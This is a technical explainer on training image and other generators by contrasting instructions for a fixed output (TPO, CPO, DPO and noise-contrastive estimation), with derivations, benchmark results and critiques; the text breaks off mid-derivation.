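# Does contrasting instructions instead of outputs teach a generator an implicit classifier of instructions?

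## What does it mean to contrast instructions instead of outputs?

Preference training fine-tunes a generative model on comparisons instead of single correct answers. For an image generator, a comparison usually involves two images made from one prompt, such as "two androids holding hands in the ruins of a dystopian world". People prefer the image in which the androids hold hands to one in which they merely stand together, so training raises the probability of the first image under that prompt relative to the second. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses this pair but proposes comparing two captions for one image instead. A language model edits the image's true caption, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". Training then raises the probability of the unchanged image under the true caption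 relative to its probability under the edited caption.

An *output contrast* is preference training with two outputs for one instruction, and an *instruction contrast* is training with two instructions for one output. An instruction can be a text prompt, a control image such as a depth map, a command to a robot, or a written constitution for a language model. We write $c$ for the instruction and $x$ for the output.

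Contrasting instructions has the form of a classification problem, such as picking the caption that belongs to a given image. A generator trained this way can learn to make relative judgements about instructions without a separate classifier network. If training comes close to its optimum and the wrong instructions come from a suitable source, the model's probabilities show how much better one instruction fits a given output than another does. This does not by itself make the model a good generator, because comparing instructions for one output doesn't determine how often the model should produce that output. It also doesn't ensure that the model follows instructions, since it is often easy to guess the instruction behind an output that fails to satisfy it.

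### Reading a generator backwards

A conditional generator defines a probability distribution $p(x|c)$ over outputs for each instruction. Bayes' rule converts it into the *instruction posterior*, the probability that $c$ was the instruction given, judged from the output $x$:

$$p(c|x) = \frac{p(x|c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x)=\sum_{c'} p(x|c')\,p(c').$$

The prior $p(c)$ is how common the instruction is before the output is known. The denominator $p(x)$, the *output marginal*, is how often the generator produces $x$, averaged over instructions.

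Suppose the only possible captions are "inside" and "outside", both are equally common, and the generator makes a certain picture eight times as probable under "inside" as under "outside". The posterior for "inside" given that picture is then 8/9. If "outside" were eight times as common as "inside", the posterior would be 1/2 with the same generator.

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) takes the prior out of the comparison. It measures how strongly one output and one instruction indicate each other:

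$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,c) = \log\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)} = \log\frac{p(c|x)}{p(c)}.$$

With equally common captions, the PMI of the picture is about 0.58 with "inside" and about −1.50 with "outside". The gap between them is $\log 8$, and it stays $\log 8$ whatever the priors are, because for a fixed output

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,c_1)-\mathrm{PMI}(x,c_2)=\log p(x|c_1)-\log p(x|c_2).$$

So any conditional generator contains a classifier of sorts even before contrastive training. The open questions are how good that classifier is and whether contrasting instructions improves it.

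### Preference training with two outputs

A human comparison is a bare choice, so turning it into a training signal takes some model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each output has a hidden score $r(x,c)$ and that only the difference between scores matters:

$$P(x^+ \text{ preferred to } x^- \mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x^+,c)-r(x^-,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

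Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 2 gives the better output an 88% chance of winning.

The older procedure first fits a separate network to these scores and then trains the generator against it with reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate network, and their method, DPO, is the template for nearly everything that follows. They start from the same goal as the older procedure: maximise the expected score, minus a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, which is a frozen copy of the generator from before the training. The penalty keeps the generator near the outputs on which the scores are accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A constant $\beta$ sets its strength. The best generator under this goal has a closed form,

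$$p^*(x|c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)\,\exp\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(c)$ would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the score instead:

$$r(x,c)=\beta\,h(x,c)+\beta\log Z(c), \qquad h(x,c)=\log p^*(x|c)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x|c).$$

The *log-ratio* $h$ measures how much more probable the output has become, under that instruction, than it was for the reference model. Comparing two outputs for the same instruction subtracts one score from the other, so $Z(c)$ cancels. This leaves an ordinary classification loss that contains only the generator being trained and its frozen copy.

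Each step of this training raises the log-probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other, and it does so more strongly when the current log-ratios rank the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

### Holding the output fixed

Here are the two losses for a single training example, with $h$ now computed from the generator being trained. The superscript $+$ marks the better or matching member of a pair. We call the mismatched instruction $c^-$ the *negative instruction*.

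| | Output contrast | Instruction contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | the instruction $c$ | the output $x$ |
| Varied | the outputs $x^+$, $x^-$ | the instructions $c^+$, $c^-$ |
| Loss | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(x^+,c)-h(x^-,c)]\big)$ | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(x,c^+)-h(x,c^-)]\big)$ |

Only one thing changes, namely which argument of $h$ differs between the two terms. In code this can be a very small edit.

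The justification needs more care than the edit does. If one takes the DPO formula for the score and compares two instructions with it, the leftover terms are $\log Z(c^+)$ and $\log Z(c^-)$. These are different numbers and do not cancel. Xian and colleagues get round this by starting from the other end. They let the score describe a preferred distribution over instructions given the output, so the log-ratio in their derivation is $\log p^*(c|x)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(c|x)$ and the unknown normaliser is $Z(x)$, which both instructions share. Then they apply Bayes' rule. Instructions come from a dataset and not from the model, so $p(c)$ is the same for the trained model and the reference, and

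$$\log\frac{p^*(c|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c|x)}=\log\frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x|c)}-\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

The last term depends only on the output, so it is the same for $c^+$ and $c^-$ and cancels, leaving the loss in the right-hand column.

This derivation provides most of the case for an implicit classifier, because the difference $h(x,c^+)-h(x,c^-)$ is the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of the right instruction against the wrong one, compared with the reference model. It also shows the main reason for caution. If a change in the output marginal multiplies $p(x|c)$ by the same factor for both instructions, the factor cancels and the loss stays the same.

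### Why researchers wanted the change

Two generated images differ in many ways. One may match the prompt better but also have duller colours, a different background or a misshapen hand. Xian and colleagues point out that human preferences between images mix picture quality, agreement with the prompt and personal taste, which makes the labels a noisy measure of agreement with the prompt.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, ran into the problem with control images, such as a stick-figure pose that the generated person should adopt. To build output contrasts, they generated 20 images for each prompt, measured how well each followed the pose, and kept the best and the worst. They also required the winner to score clearly higher on an automatic measure of image quality, which removed around half the pairs. Even so, one winning image followed the pose better but had a round artifact on the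 back of a motorcycle. Training on that pair pushes the model towards the artifact as well as the pose. The problem is worse with edge maps, because the edges of two images can differ in ways that are hard to see in the pixels, while their colours differ obviously.

The solution relies on agreement being a property of the image and instruction together, so a comparison can vary either one. When one image is compared against two candidate poses, any artifact in the image is present in both terms of the comparison and cannot make either pose a better match. Likewise, a photograph is equally sharp and pretty whichever of two captions it is paired with.

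Lyu and colleagues also argue mathematically that contrasting instructions gives a less noisy loss. To first order, the variance of an output contrast has three parts, which come from differences in agreement, irrelevant differences, and the correlation between the two. Fixing the image leaves only the agreement part. I wouldn't call this suggestive, because the conclusion also needs two assumptions that may fail. The agreement part must be no larger for altered instructions than for regenerated images, and the correlation must not be so negative that it was already cancelling the noise from irrelevant differences.

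Keeping the image fixed controls only for differences between images. An edited caption can be clumsier or stranger than the original, and Xian and colleagues list unnatural edits among the limitations of their method. A model could learn to lower the probability of images under odd-sounding captions instead of learning what "outside" means. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on how the designer chooses the negative instructions.

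Another motive was to save compute. Comparing generated images is still a standard way to tune image models, and *SPROUT* (2026) reports that generating and scoring the images takes more than half of each training iteration. Editing a caption with a language model takes very little compute. For control images, Lyu and colleagues needed to generate only one image per pair, compared with 20 for their output contrasts.

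### Denoising error in place of probability

Both losses require $\log p(x|c)$. A language model computes it directly by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in $x$. Many image generators are diffusion models, which can't compute it this way.

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes the training method that most later work follows. Each training step blends a clean image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, at a noise level $t$ picked at random from 1,000 levels, to make a noisy image $x_t$. A network receives $x_t$ and $t$, along with the instruction $c$ if the model is conditional, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step.

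The link to probability is easiest to see through the caption. A caption that fits the picture helps the network separate picture from noise, so the error drops. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, make this exact:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,c)=\frac12\int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\alpha|c)\|^2\Big]\,d\alpha.$$

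Here $\alpha$ is the noise level, expressed as the log signal-to-noise ratio, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the best possible denoiser. PMI is half the total drop in denoising error from adding the caption, and it is negative when the caption makes the image less likely. A real network only approximates the best denoiser, and because the errors with and without the caption enter with opposite signs, its estimate of PMI can be too high or too low.

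*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) used the same link to build a *diffusion classifier*, which labels an image by finding the prompt under which the model denoises it best. At the time, the theory guaranteed only that a weighted sum of denoising errors bounds the log-likelihood. This was weak justification for a classifier, because the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood might differ from prompt to prompt. *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (Li and Yan, 2024) later showed that, for an accurate denoiser and many small noise steps, the weighted error approximately equals $-\log p(x|c)$ plus a constant that depends on neither the image nor the prompt. The constant can be very large, but it cancels in every comparison.

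*Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the losses people use in practice reweight the likelihood bound to put more or less emphasis on different noise levels. Ho and colleagues weighted the squared errors equally because the pictures came out better. On a standard set of small images, this lowered FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 13.51 to 3.17, but slightly worsened the bound on likelihood, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension. Li and colleagues also used equal weights in their classifier, after finding that other weights hurt accuracy. Li and Yan's theorem covers the original weights but not equal weights. Denoising error is therefore a principled stand-in for likelihood in the ideal case, but the version used in practice is a well-motivated heuristic.

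With the stand-in, the log-ratio becomes the amount by which training has reduced the denoising error. Write $e(x,c)$ for the squared error on one random draw of noise. Then, up to a positive factor,

$$h(x,c)\;\approx\; e_{\text{ref}}(x,c)-e_{\text{trained}}(x,c).$$

Substituting this into the left-hand loss in the table gives Diffusion-DPO, the usual form of DPO for image models. Substituting it into the right-hand loss gives the version that Lyu and colleagues derive for instructions. Both evaluate the loss at one random noise level at a time, which gives an upper bound on the loss one would ideally minimise.

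Keeping the image fixed allows a steadier comparison between instructions. Li and colleagues tested a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog against the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed". The error varied widely from one draw of noise to the next, but the difference between the two prompts' errors on the same draw varied much less. An instruction contrast can use this pairing directly, because both instructions apply to the same noisy image.

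## How is a generator trained to prefer the right instruction for a fixed output?

Most of the evidence on images comes from two methods published in 2025. Text Preference Optimization (TPO), by Xian and colleagues, contrasts captions. Condition Preference Optimization (CPO), by Lyu and colleagues, contrasts control images such as poses and depth maps. Both start from the instruction-contrast loss, with denoising errors in place of probabilities. Write

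$$d_\theta = e_\theta(x,c^+)-e_\theta(x,c^-)$$

for the denoising error under the matching instruction minus the error under the negative instruction. The subscript $\theta$ marks the generator being trained, and $d_{\text{ref}}$ is the same difference for the reference model. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(-\alpha\,(d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where the positive constant $\alpha$ combines $\beta$ with the weight on each noise level. The loss falls when the matching instruction's advantage over the negative one grows beyond what it was before training. The methods differ mainly in where the negative instruction comes from.

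### Editing a true caption

Xian and colleagues start with a public dataset of captioned images, most of them high-quality pictures from the generator DALL·E 3, and assume that each caption is accurate. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrites the caption, following one of four principles:

- Content edits add, remove or replace objects, or change their number, as from "three trees" to "five trees".
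- Attribute edits change material, texture or artistic style.
- Spatial edits change poses, motion or the arrangement of objects.
- Contextual edits change the background, weather, lighting or setting.

Gemini is instructed to change one element of the caption, avoid colour changes, and write a new caption that differs in meaning but would produce a similar-looking picture. A caption for a very different scene would be easy to reject and would teach the generator little. But the template includes only the original caption, so Gemini edits it without seeing the image. If Gemini adds morning mist to a forest scene, the image may already contain mist. In that case, training lowers the probability of the image under a true caption.

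TPO comes in two versions. TDPO applies the paired loss above. TKTO adapts Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each example instead of a pair. Let $\omega$ be $+1$ for a true caption and $-1$ for an edited one. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{TKTO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\omega\,[\beta h(x,c)-z_0]\big)\Big].$$

The baseline $z_0$ measures how far the generator has drifted from the reference model overall. In practice it is the average of $\beta h$ over a batch, or zero if that average is negative, and no gradient flows through it. The loss falls when a true caption's score rises above the baseline or an edited caption's score falls below it. TKTO scores each caption separately, so a change that makes an image more probable under both captions can affect its loss but would cancel in TDPO.

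Xian and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator from 2022, in two stages, updating only its denoising network. They first fine-tuned it on the whole dataset with the ordinary denoising loss for 17,500 steps, until that loss stopped falling. They then applied TDPO or TKTO to the first 100,000 items, with $\beta=5000$, and capped the error under edited captions because picture quality deteriorated otherwise. The first stage matters for interpreting the results because Stable Diffusion 1.5 can improve a good deal just by imitating pictures from DALL·E 3, a much stronger generator.

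### Captions against images

For a fair comparison, Xian and colleagues built output contrasts from the same edited captions. The preferred image came from the dataset, and the fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the rejected image from the edited caption. They used these pairs for training with Diffusion-DPO and its KTO counterpart.

Automatic scorers then compared each model's pictures with those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIP measures how well an image matches a text, while PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are networks that predict human preferences. PartiPrompts is a set of more than 1,600 prompts, and the table gives the percentage of them on which each model beat the original.

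| Training | PickScore | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 69.1 | 52.4 | 63.3 | 73.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 64.9 |
| TDPO | 74.6 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 78.8 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 73.5 | 52.6 | 63.7 | 71.6 |
| TKTO | 73.6 | 57.3 | 70.6 | 77.3 |

Contrasting captions did at least as well as contrasting images on every scorer for this prompt set. The pattern was similar on the three other prompt sets, though Diffusion-KTO beat TKTO on PickScore in two of them.

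However, much of the gain over the original model comes from the first stage. The captions added about five points to the win rate on CLIP, the scorer closest to what the method is meant to improve. This effect is probably real, since sampling error on a win rate is about 1.2 points with this many prompts, but it is modest, because a model that matched prompts no better than the original would win about half the time.

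Diffusion-DPO looks like a weak baseline in this table, since it did worse than the first stage alone on HPSv2 and ImageReward. Xian and colleagues also made the losing images with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a much better generator. This raised Diffusion-DPO to 64.1 on HPSv2 and 73.4 on ImageReward, but lowered it to 48.7 on CLIP. TDPO still did better on all three metrics, so its advantage doesn't depend on one poor choice of losing images.

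The results were different when Xian and colleagues trained on human labels from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people chose between two images. Their methods used only the winning images and edited captions, while the standard methods used both images. TKTO beat Diffusion-KTO on CLIP, by 63.8 to 60.0 on Pick-a-Pic prompts and by 59.6 to 54.3 on PartiPrompts. But on the same two prompt sets it lost on HPSv2, by 71.4 to 84.4 and by 68.9 to 86.2, and on ImageReward, by three or four points.

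Xian and colleagues suggest that TKTO falls short because it doesn't use the human preferences. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain fine-tuning on only the winning images scored 84.2 and 85.7 on HPSv2, well above TKTO. Xian and colleagues copied the figures for plain fine-tuning and Diffusion-KTO from earlier published work, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. Still, we would expect holding the image fixed to produce this split between scorers, since comparing two captions shows which one agrees better with the image but doesn't directly show which picture people find more attractive.

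Xian and colleagues also retrained both versions, leaving out one kind of edit at a time. Dropping content edits lowered the CLIP win rate from 57.3 to 55.6 for TDPO and to 56.1 for TKTO. They say this is because content edits affect a prompt's meaning most directly. Dropping contextual edits hurt TKTO just as much on CLIP and much more on PickScore, which fell from 73.6 to 69.2.

TKTO improved slightly without spatial edits, from 70.6 to 72.8 on HPSv2 and from 77.3 to 78 on ImageReward. The proposed reason is that captions often don't specify the viewpoint, which makes "left" and "right" ambiguous. That is plausible, but most of these differences are one or two points, close to the sampling error. Making two or three edits to each caption instead of one did not consistently help or hurt.

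### Using the generator's own mistakes

Lyu and colleagues don't have to guess which instructions a generator might confuse. They worked with ControlNet, an add-on that lets Stable Diffusion follow a control image, and built each training example in three steps:

1. Take a real photograph and its correct control map, such as the skeleton of a person's pose.
2. Generate a new picture from that map.
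3. Run a detector on the new picture and use the map it finds as the negative instruction.

The fixed output is still the original photograph. Suppose the photograph's skeleton has a lowered arm but the generator draws a raised one. The detector returns a skeleton with a raised arm, and training increases the photograph's probability given the lowered-arm skeleton relative to its probability given the raised-arm one. So each negative instruction comes from an error the generator made. When the generator makes no error, the two skeletons are nearly identical and the example has little effect.

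This recipe allows a shortcut. In the pose and segmentation datasets, people drew the correct maps and a detector produced the negative ones, so a model could partly learn to tell human annotation from detector output, regardless of the photograph. The edge and depth datasets avoid this problem because the same detectors produced both maps.

### From classification loss to hinge

The gradient of the shared loss is

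$$\nabla_\theta L=\alpha\,\sigma\big(\alpha(d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\nabla_\theta d_\theta.$$

Each step therefore lowers $d_\theta$, with a weight that depends on progress so far. The sigmoid is 1/2 at the start, when the trained and reference models are identical, and shrinks towards zero as the trained model improves. With $\alpha=2500$, lowering $d_\theta$ by 0.001 from its starting value reduces the sigmoid to about 0.08.

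Lyu and colleagues point out that $d_\theta$ resembles a *triplet loss*, a standard tool for learning similarity. A triplet loss pulls an "anchor" towards a positive example and pushes it away from a negative one. Here the anchor is the noise that was actually added to the image, and the other two members are the model's predictions of it under the matching and mismatched maps. Triplet losses usually stop pushing once the negative is further away than the positive by a set margin $m$. Lyu and colleagues wanted this feature because their negative maps are often only slightly wrong, so their final loss is a hinge:

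$$L_{\text{CPO}}=\lambda_{\text{CPO}}\max(d_\theta+m,\,0).$$

The push stops when the error under the matching map is lower by at least $m$, a margin set between 0.005 and 0.05. Training also includes the ordinary denoising loss to preserve picture quality.

The printed formula for the weight is almost certainly a misprint. The paper gives $\lambda_{\text{CPO}}=\alpha(d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}})$, treated as a constant during differentiation, with no sigmoid. This weight would be zero at the start, and would turn negative as soon as the model improved on the reference. While the hinge is active, the gradient would be

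$$\alpha(d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}})\nabla_\theta d_\theta=\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac{\alpha}{2}(d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}})^2,$$

which pulls $d_\theta$ back towards its value in the reference model and so works against the purpose of training. The text says that the final version drops the outer factor $\alpha$, since a large value can destabilise training. Applied to the gradient above, that leaves $\lambda_{\text{CPO}}=\sigma(\alpha(d_\theta-d_{\text{ref}}))$, which behaves sensibly and is presumably what they used.

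### How closely the images follow the controls

Lyu and colleagues tested control by generating images from control maps, running detectors on the images and comparing the detected maps with the originals. They measured pose accuracy by mean average precision (mAP) and segmentation accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between intended and detected regions. Both run from 0 to 100. Detectors make mistakes even on real photographs, so their score on those photographs is an effective ceiling for generated images.

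| Control and dataset | Starting model | Before | After CPO | Ceiling | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, COCO-Pose (mAP) | ControlNet | 72.53 | 87.98 | 92.54 | 77% |
| Pose, HumanArt (mAP) | ControlNet | 34.52 | 45.71 | 50.03 | 72% |
| Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU) | ControlNet++ | 43.64 | 44.81 | 55.07 | 10% |
| Segmentation, COCO-Stuff (mIoU) | ControlNet++ | 34.56 | 35.49 | 41.32 | 14% |
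| Canny edges (F1) | ControlNet++ | 38.03 | 39.28 | 100 | 2% |

The pose results are far better than the others, but the comparison is uneven because Lyu and colleagues started from plain ControlNet for pose and from ControlNet++ for the rest. Earlier training had already optimised ControlNet++ for following control maps, which left less room for easy improvement. Familiarity with the data may also help. GLIGEN, an older system that also trained on COCO-Pose, scores 87.84 there, almost the same as CPO. HumanArt provides stronger evidence because neither system trained on its pictures, which are mostly cartoon-style. CPO scores 45.71 there and GLIGEN 39.88, though CPO's pictures also moved further from the real ones, with FID rising from 32.2 to 39.9.

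The same detectors produced the negative maps and graded the results, so a model could score well by fitting the detectors' particular errors. A small human study gives some reassurance. Fifteen people saw 25 examples each for soft edges and depth, and picked the image most consistent with the control. They chose CPO 48% of the time for edges and 47% for depth, against 38% and 40% for ControlNet++. The remaining votes went to a third system.

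Lyu and colleagues compared CPO directly with DPO only on pose, because building an equivalent set of image pairs for Canny edges would have taken more than 5,000 GPU-days. They evaluated five checkpoints from each training run. CPO followed the poses more accurately at the same FID and had a better FID at the same accuracy. This is more informative than comparing single final scores, since a method can often improve control by making the pictures worse. However, the comparison covers only one task on one old generator. For the newer FLUX, Lyu and colleagues give example pictures but no measurements.

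They attribute the advantage to the lower variance of their loss, but that argument can fail. For example, if agreement and irrelevant differences each had variance 1 and their covariance was −0.8, the output contrast would have a total variance of 0.4, lower than the 1 that remains after fixing the image. The proof also treats the two inputs in a comparison as small departures from a common baseline, which is doubtful for output contrasts because two separately generated images can be far apart. The comparison on poses supports the method, but it measures final performance, not the variance of the loss.

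### Changing the image as well as the caption

Some related methods also use two captions but don't hold the image fixed. Saeidi, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Caption Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models*, started with pairs of images that people had ranked and gave each image its own caption. Their loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(x^+,c^+)-h(x^-,c^-)]\big),$$

where $c^-$ is the caption for the less popular image. In the simplest version, a vision-language model writes both captions, so both can be accurate. Training then lowers the probability of the losing image under a caption that describes it correctly. Nothing in this loss teaches the generator which of two captions belongs to an image, and because neither argument stays fixed, the unknown normalisers have no reason to cancel.

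The best-performing version comes closer to an instruction contrast because it distorts the losing image's caption. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it scored 0.510 on GenEval, a test of objects, counts, colours and positions, compared with 0.486 for Diffusion-DPO. Most of the improvement came from counting, where the score rose from 0.46 to 0.54. The position score was 0.05, below the untrained model's 0.09. These results may show that better captions help preference training, but they provide little evidence about holding an image fixed.

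*InstructEngine* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the result least favorable to instruction contrasts. Its dataset has about 25,000 examples, each with two contrasting instructions and one image per instruction. Each example provides two output contrasts, which compare the images under one instruction, and two instruction contrasts, which compare the instructions for one image. Training the generator SDXL on the output contrasts alone raised its average ImageReward score from 0.61 to 0.87. Adding the instruction contrasts reduced the score to 0.16, far below the original 0.61, and also worsened the match between text and image.

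Lu and colleagues suggest two causes, which they describe as hypotheses. Choosing between texts given an image reverses the causal direction of generation, and two similar instructions may have nearly identical internal representations. Neither fits easily with their own successful loss, which puts both output contrasts inside one sigmoid. The four terms can be regrouped:

$$[h(x_1,c_1)-h(x_2,c_1)]+[h(x_2,c_2)-h(x_1,c_2)]$$
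$$=[h(x_1,c_1)-h(x_1,c_2)]+[h(x_2,c_2)-h(x_2,c_1)].$$

The second line consists of two instruction contrasts. The successful method was therefore already a *two-way contrast*, which prefers matched pairs of instructions and outputs to swapped pairs. If reversing the causal direction were harmful in itself, it should have harmed this method too. If the two instructions produced identical predictions, the sum would be zero under either grouping.

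Apart from random differences in the noise, adding the discarded comparisons inside the same sigmoid would only double its argument. Adding them as separate losses would still push the model in the same direction at the start, when every log-ratio is zero. So the collapse probably depends on training details such as how the terms were weighted or whether anything limited the push against mismatched pairs, a limit Xian and colleagues needed. The collapse is a good reason to expect instability, but it is weak evidence that image generators can't learn from instruction contrasts.

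### Newer generators

In *VIBE*, Alekseenko, Gordeev and colleagues (2026) applied the two-way idea to image editing, where the generator receives a source picture and a command. For the command "make the chair wooden", they wrote slightly different commands such as "make the table wooden" and "make the chair wicker". Their model generated an edited image for each command, and an automatic judge filtered the results. Each image then served as the winner under its own command and as a loser under the others.

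Each training pair contrasts two outputs, but together the pairs contain the same matched and swapped terms as in the regrouping above, so at the start of training they update the model just as instruction contrasts would. Alekseenko and colleagues say this improved instruction following. Their finished editor, which uses a fairly small 1.6-billion-parameter image generator, scored 3.85 out of 5 on the ImgEdit benchmark, second among the 13 systems they compared. However, its preference training also used ranked images of its own and examples from stronger commercial editors, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the near misses.

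A simpler way to make a negative instruction is to delete words from a good one, which requires no language model. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) randomly deletes 40% to 70% of the tokens in each of 200,000 prompts, and tests the approach on both older generators and newer ones, including SANA and Stable Diffusion 3. A shortened prompt can still fit the image, as "wolf forest" fits a picture of a black wolf howling in a forest. Contrasting the full and shortened prompts can therefore teach a generator to use extra detail, while changing "inside" to "outside" teaches it to tell incompatible instructions apart.

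Many recent generators use *flow matching*, in which the network predicts a direction from noise towards data instead of predicting the noise. Contrastive Flow Matching trains that prediction to move towards the direction for the correct instruction and away from the directions for mismatched ones. *RobustSpeechFlow* (2026) adapts the idea to speech synthesis, but replaces random mismatches with corrupted versions of the same recording, which still sound plausible but no longer line up with the text. It therefore contrasts outputs again, instead of instructions. As with edited captions, the reasoning is that near misses give a stronger training signal than unrelated examples.

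*DeFlowCritic* (2026) also keeps the image fixed but trains a separate network to evaluate the instructions. For each image, it constructs up to seven wrong prompts by changing objects, counts, attributes or spatial relations. Each wrong prompt receives a score between 0 and 1 according to how much of it still matches the image, so a prompt with one error can be penalized less than a prompt with several. The separate network then provides the reward for a flow-matching generator at each step of reinforcement learning, or guides a search among candidate images. The training data still contrast instructions for the same image, but the classifier is not implicit in the generator, so a second network has to be trained.

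## What does the loss teach if it is minimised exactly?

A generator's benchmark scores can improve after training on captions for many reasons, so better scores don't show that it has learned a classifier of instructions. Theory gives a clearer answer for the ideal case of unlimited data, a flexible enough model and an exactly minimised loss. The best solution then has a formula from a statistical method older than preference training.

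### Telling real items from sampled ones

*Noise contrastive estimation* (NCE) learns how probable items are by training a classifier to tell real items from artificially sampled ones. Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced it in *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010) and developed the theory in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012). They wanted to fit models that give each item a positive score when the scores don't sum to one and computing their sum would take too long.

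Suppose 30% of real captions contain the word "sunset", compared with 10% of captions from an artificial sampler. A classifier that receives equal numbers of both, and looks only for this word, should give odds of 3 to 1 that a caption with "sunset" is real. Anyone who knows the sampler's 10% can work back from those odds to the 30%. In general, the best classifier's log-odds for an item $u$ are

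$$\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(u)}{p_{\text{noise}}(u)}.$$

The classifier learns the log-ratio of the data's probability to the noise's, so adding $\log p_{\text{noise}}(u)$ recovers the log-probability of the data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that this is the only optimum, and that the recovered probabilities add up to one without being constrained to. However, the noise must give nonzero probability to everything that occurs in the data. If the noise consists only of negative numbers, for example, the classifier learns nothing about a distribution over positive numbers.

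### Ranking candidates for a given item

Instructions and outputs come in pairs, so what we need is a version of NCE for conditional probabilities. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, worked out when it succeeds. Call the given item $a$ and the item to predict $b$. In a language model, $a$ could be the text so far and $b$ the next word. The model assigns a score $s(a,b)$, which defines the probability

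$$p(b|a)=\frac{\exp s(a,b)}{Z(a)}.$$

The normaliser $Z(a)$ can vary with the given item $a$. For each real pair, the method samples $K$ negatives from a fixed distribution $q(b)$ and subtracts $\log q(b)$ from every candidate's score. Ma and Collins compared a *ranking objective*, which rewards the model for picking the real item out of all $K+1$ candidates, with a *binary objective*, which classifies each candidate separately as real or sampled.

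The ranking objective is provably consistent, meaning that if some setting of the parameters gives the correct $p(b|a)$, the estimate converges to it as the data grow. This holds for any number of negatives, even one. The binary objective has the same guarantee only if $Z(a)$ is the same for every given item $a$.

The ranking proof is easiest to follow with one negative. Fix $a$, draw one candidate from $p(b|a)$ and another from $q(b)$, and shuffle them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $b_1$ is the real one is

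$$\frac{p(b_1|a)/q(b_1)}{p(b_1|a)/q(b_1)+p(b_2|a)/q(b_2)}.$$

The ranking objective is the negative of the average cross-entropy between this true probability and the model's prediction, and cross-entropy is lowest when the two match. A model with the correct $p(b|a)$ matches the true probability on every pair of candidates, because $Z(a)$ enters both scores and cancels. Conversely, $q$ gives every candidate some chance of appearing, so a model at the optimum must match on every pair. This fixes the difference between any two scores for the same $a$, so the scores can be off only by an amount that depends on $a$ alone, and that amount cancels when we convert scores to probabilities.

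Ma and Collins also give a small case in which the binary objective fails. For two given items and the same two candidates, the true probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4 for the first item, and 1/2 and 1/2 for the second. The model has one adjustable number for the first of these four probabilities and another that the other three share. Setting these numbers to 1 and 3 gives the correct probabilities, with normalisers of 4 and 6. But the binary objective fits the probabilities directly, up to one common factor, so the shared number has to fit 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2 at once and ends up at their average, 7/12. The estimated odds for the first given item are then 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 3.

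The binary objective's weaker guarantee doesn't always hurt in practice. In a language-modelling test with a small network and 1,600 negatives, it reached a perplexity of 104.8, better than the ranking objective's 110.6. Ma and Collins suggest that the network was flexible enough to keep its normaliser nearly constant.

### Turning the theorem around

The theorem holds whichever half of the pair is given. For an instruction contrast, the output $x$ is given and the model ranks instructions. The loss

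$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h(x,c^+)-h(x,c^-)]\big)$$

is then the ranking objective with one negative, and $\beta h(x,c)$ takes the place of the score.

Ma and Collins don't discuss generators, and their negatives don't depend on the given item, so the formula below is a derivation from their argument and not one of their theorems. Suppose the matching instruction comes from $p(c|x)$ and the negative instruction comes independently from $q(c|x)$, which gives every instruction some probability. The same proof works separately for each output. At the minimum,

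$$\beta[h(x,c_1)-h(x,c_2)]=\log\frac{p(c_1|x)}{q(c_1|x)}-\log\frac{p(c_2|x)}{q(c_2|x)}$$

for every pair of instructions, which is equivalent to

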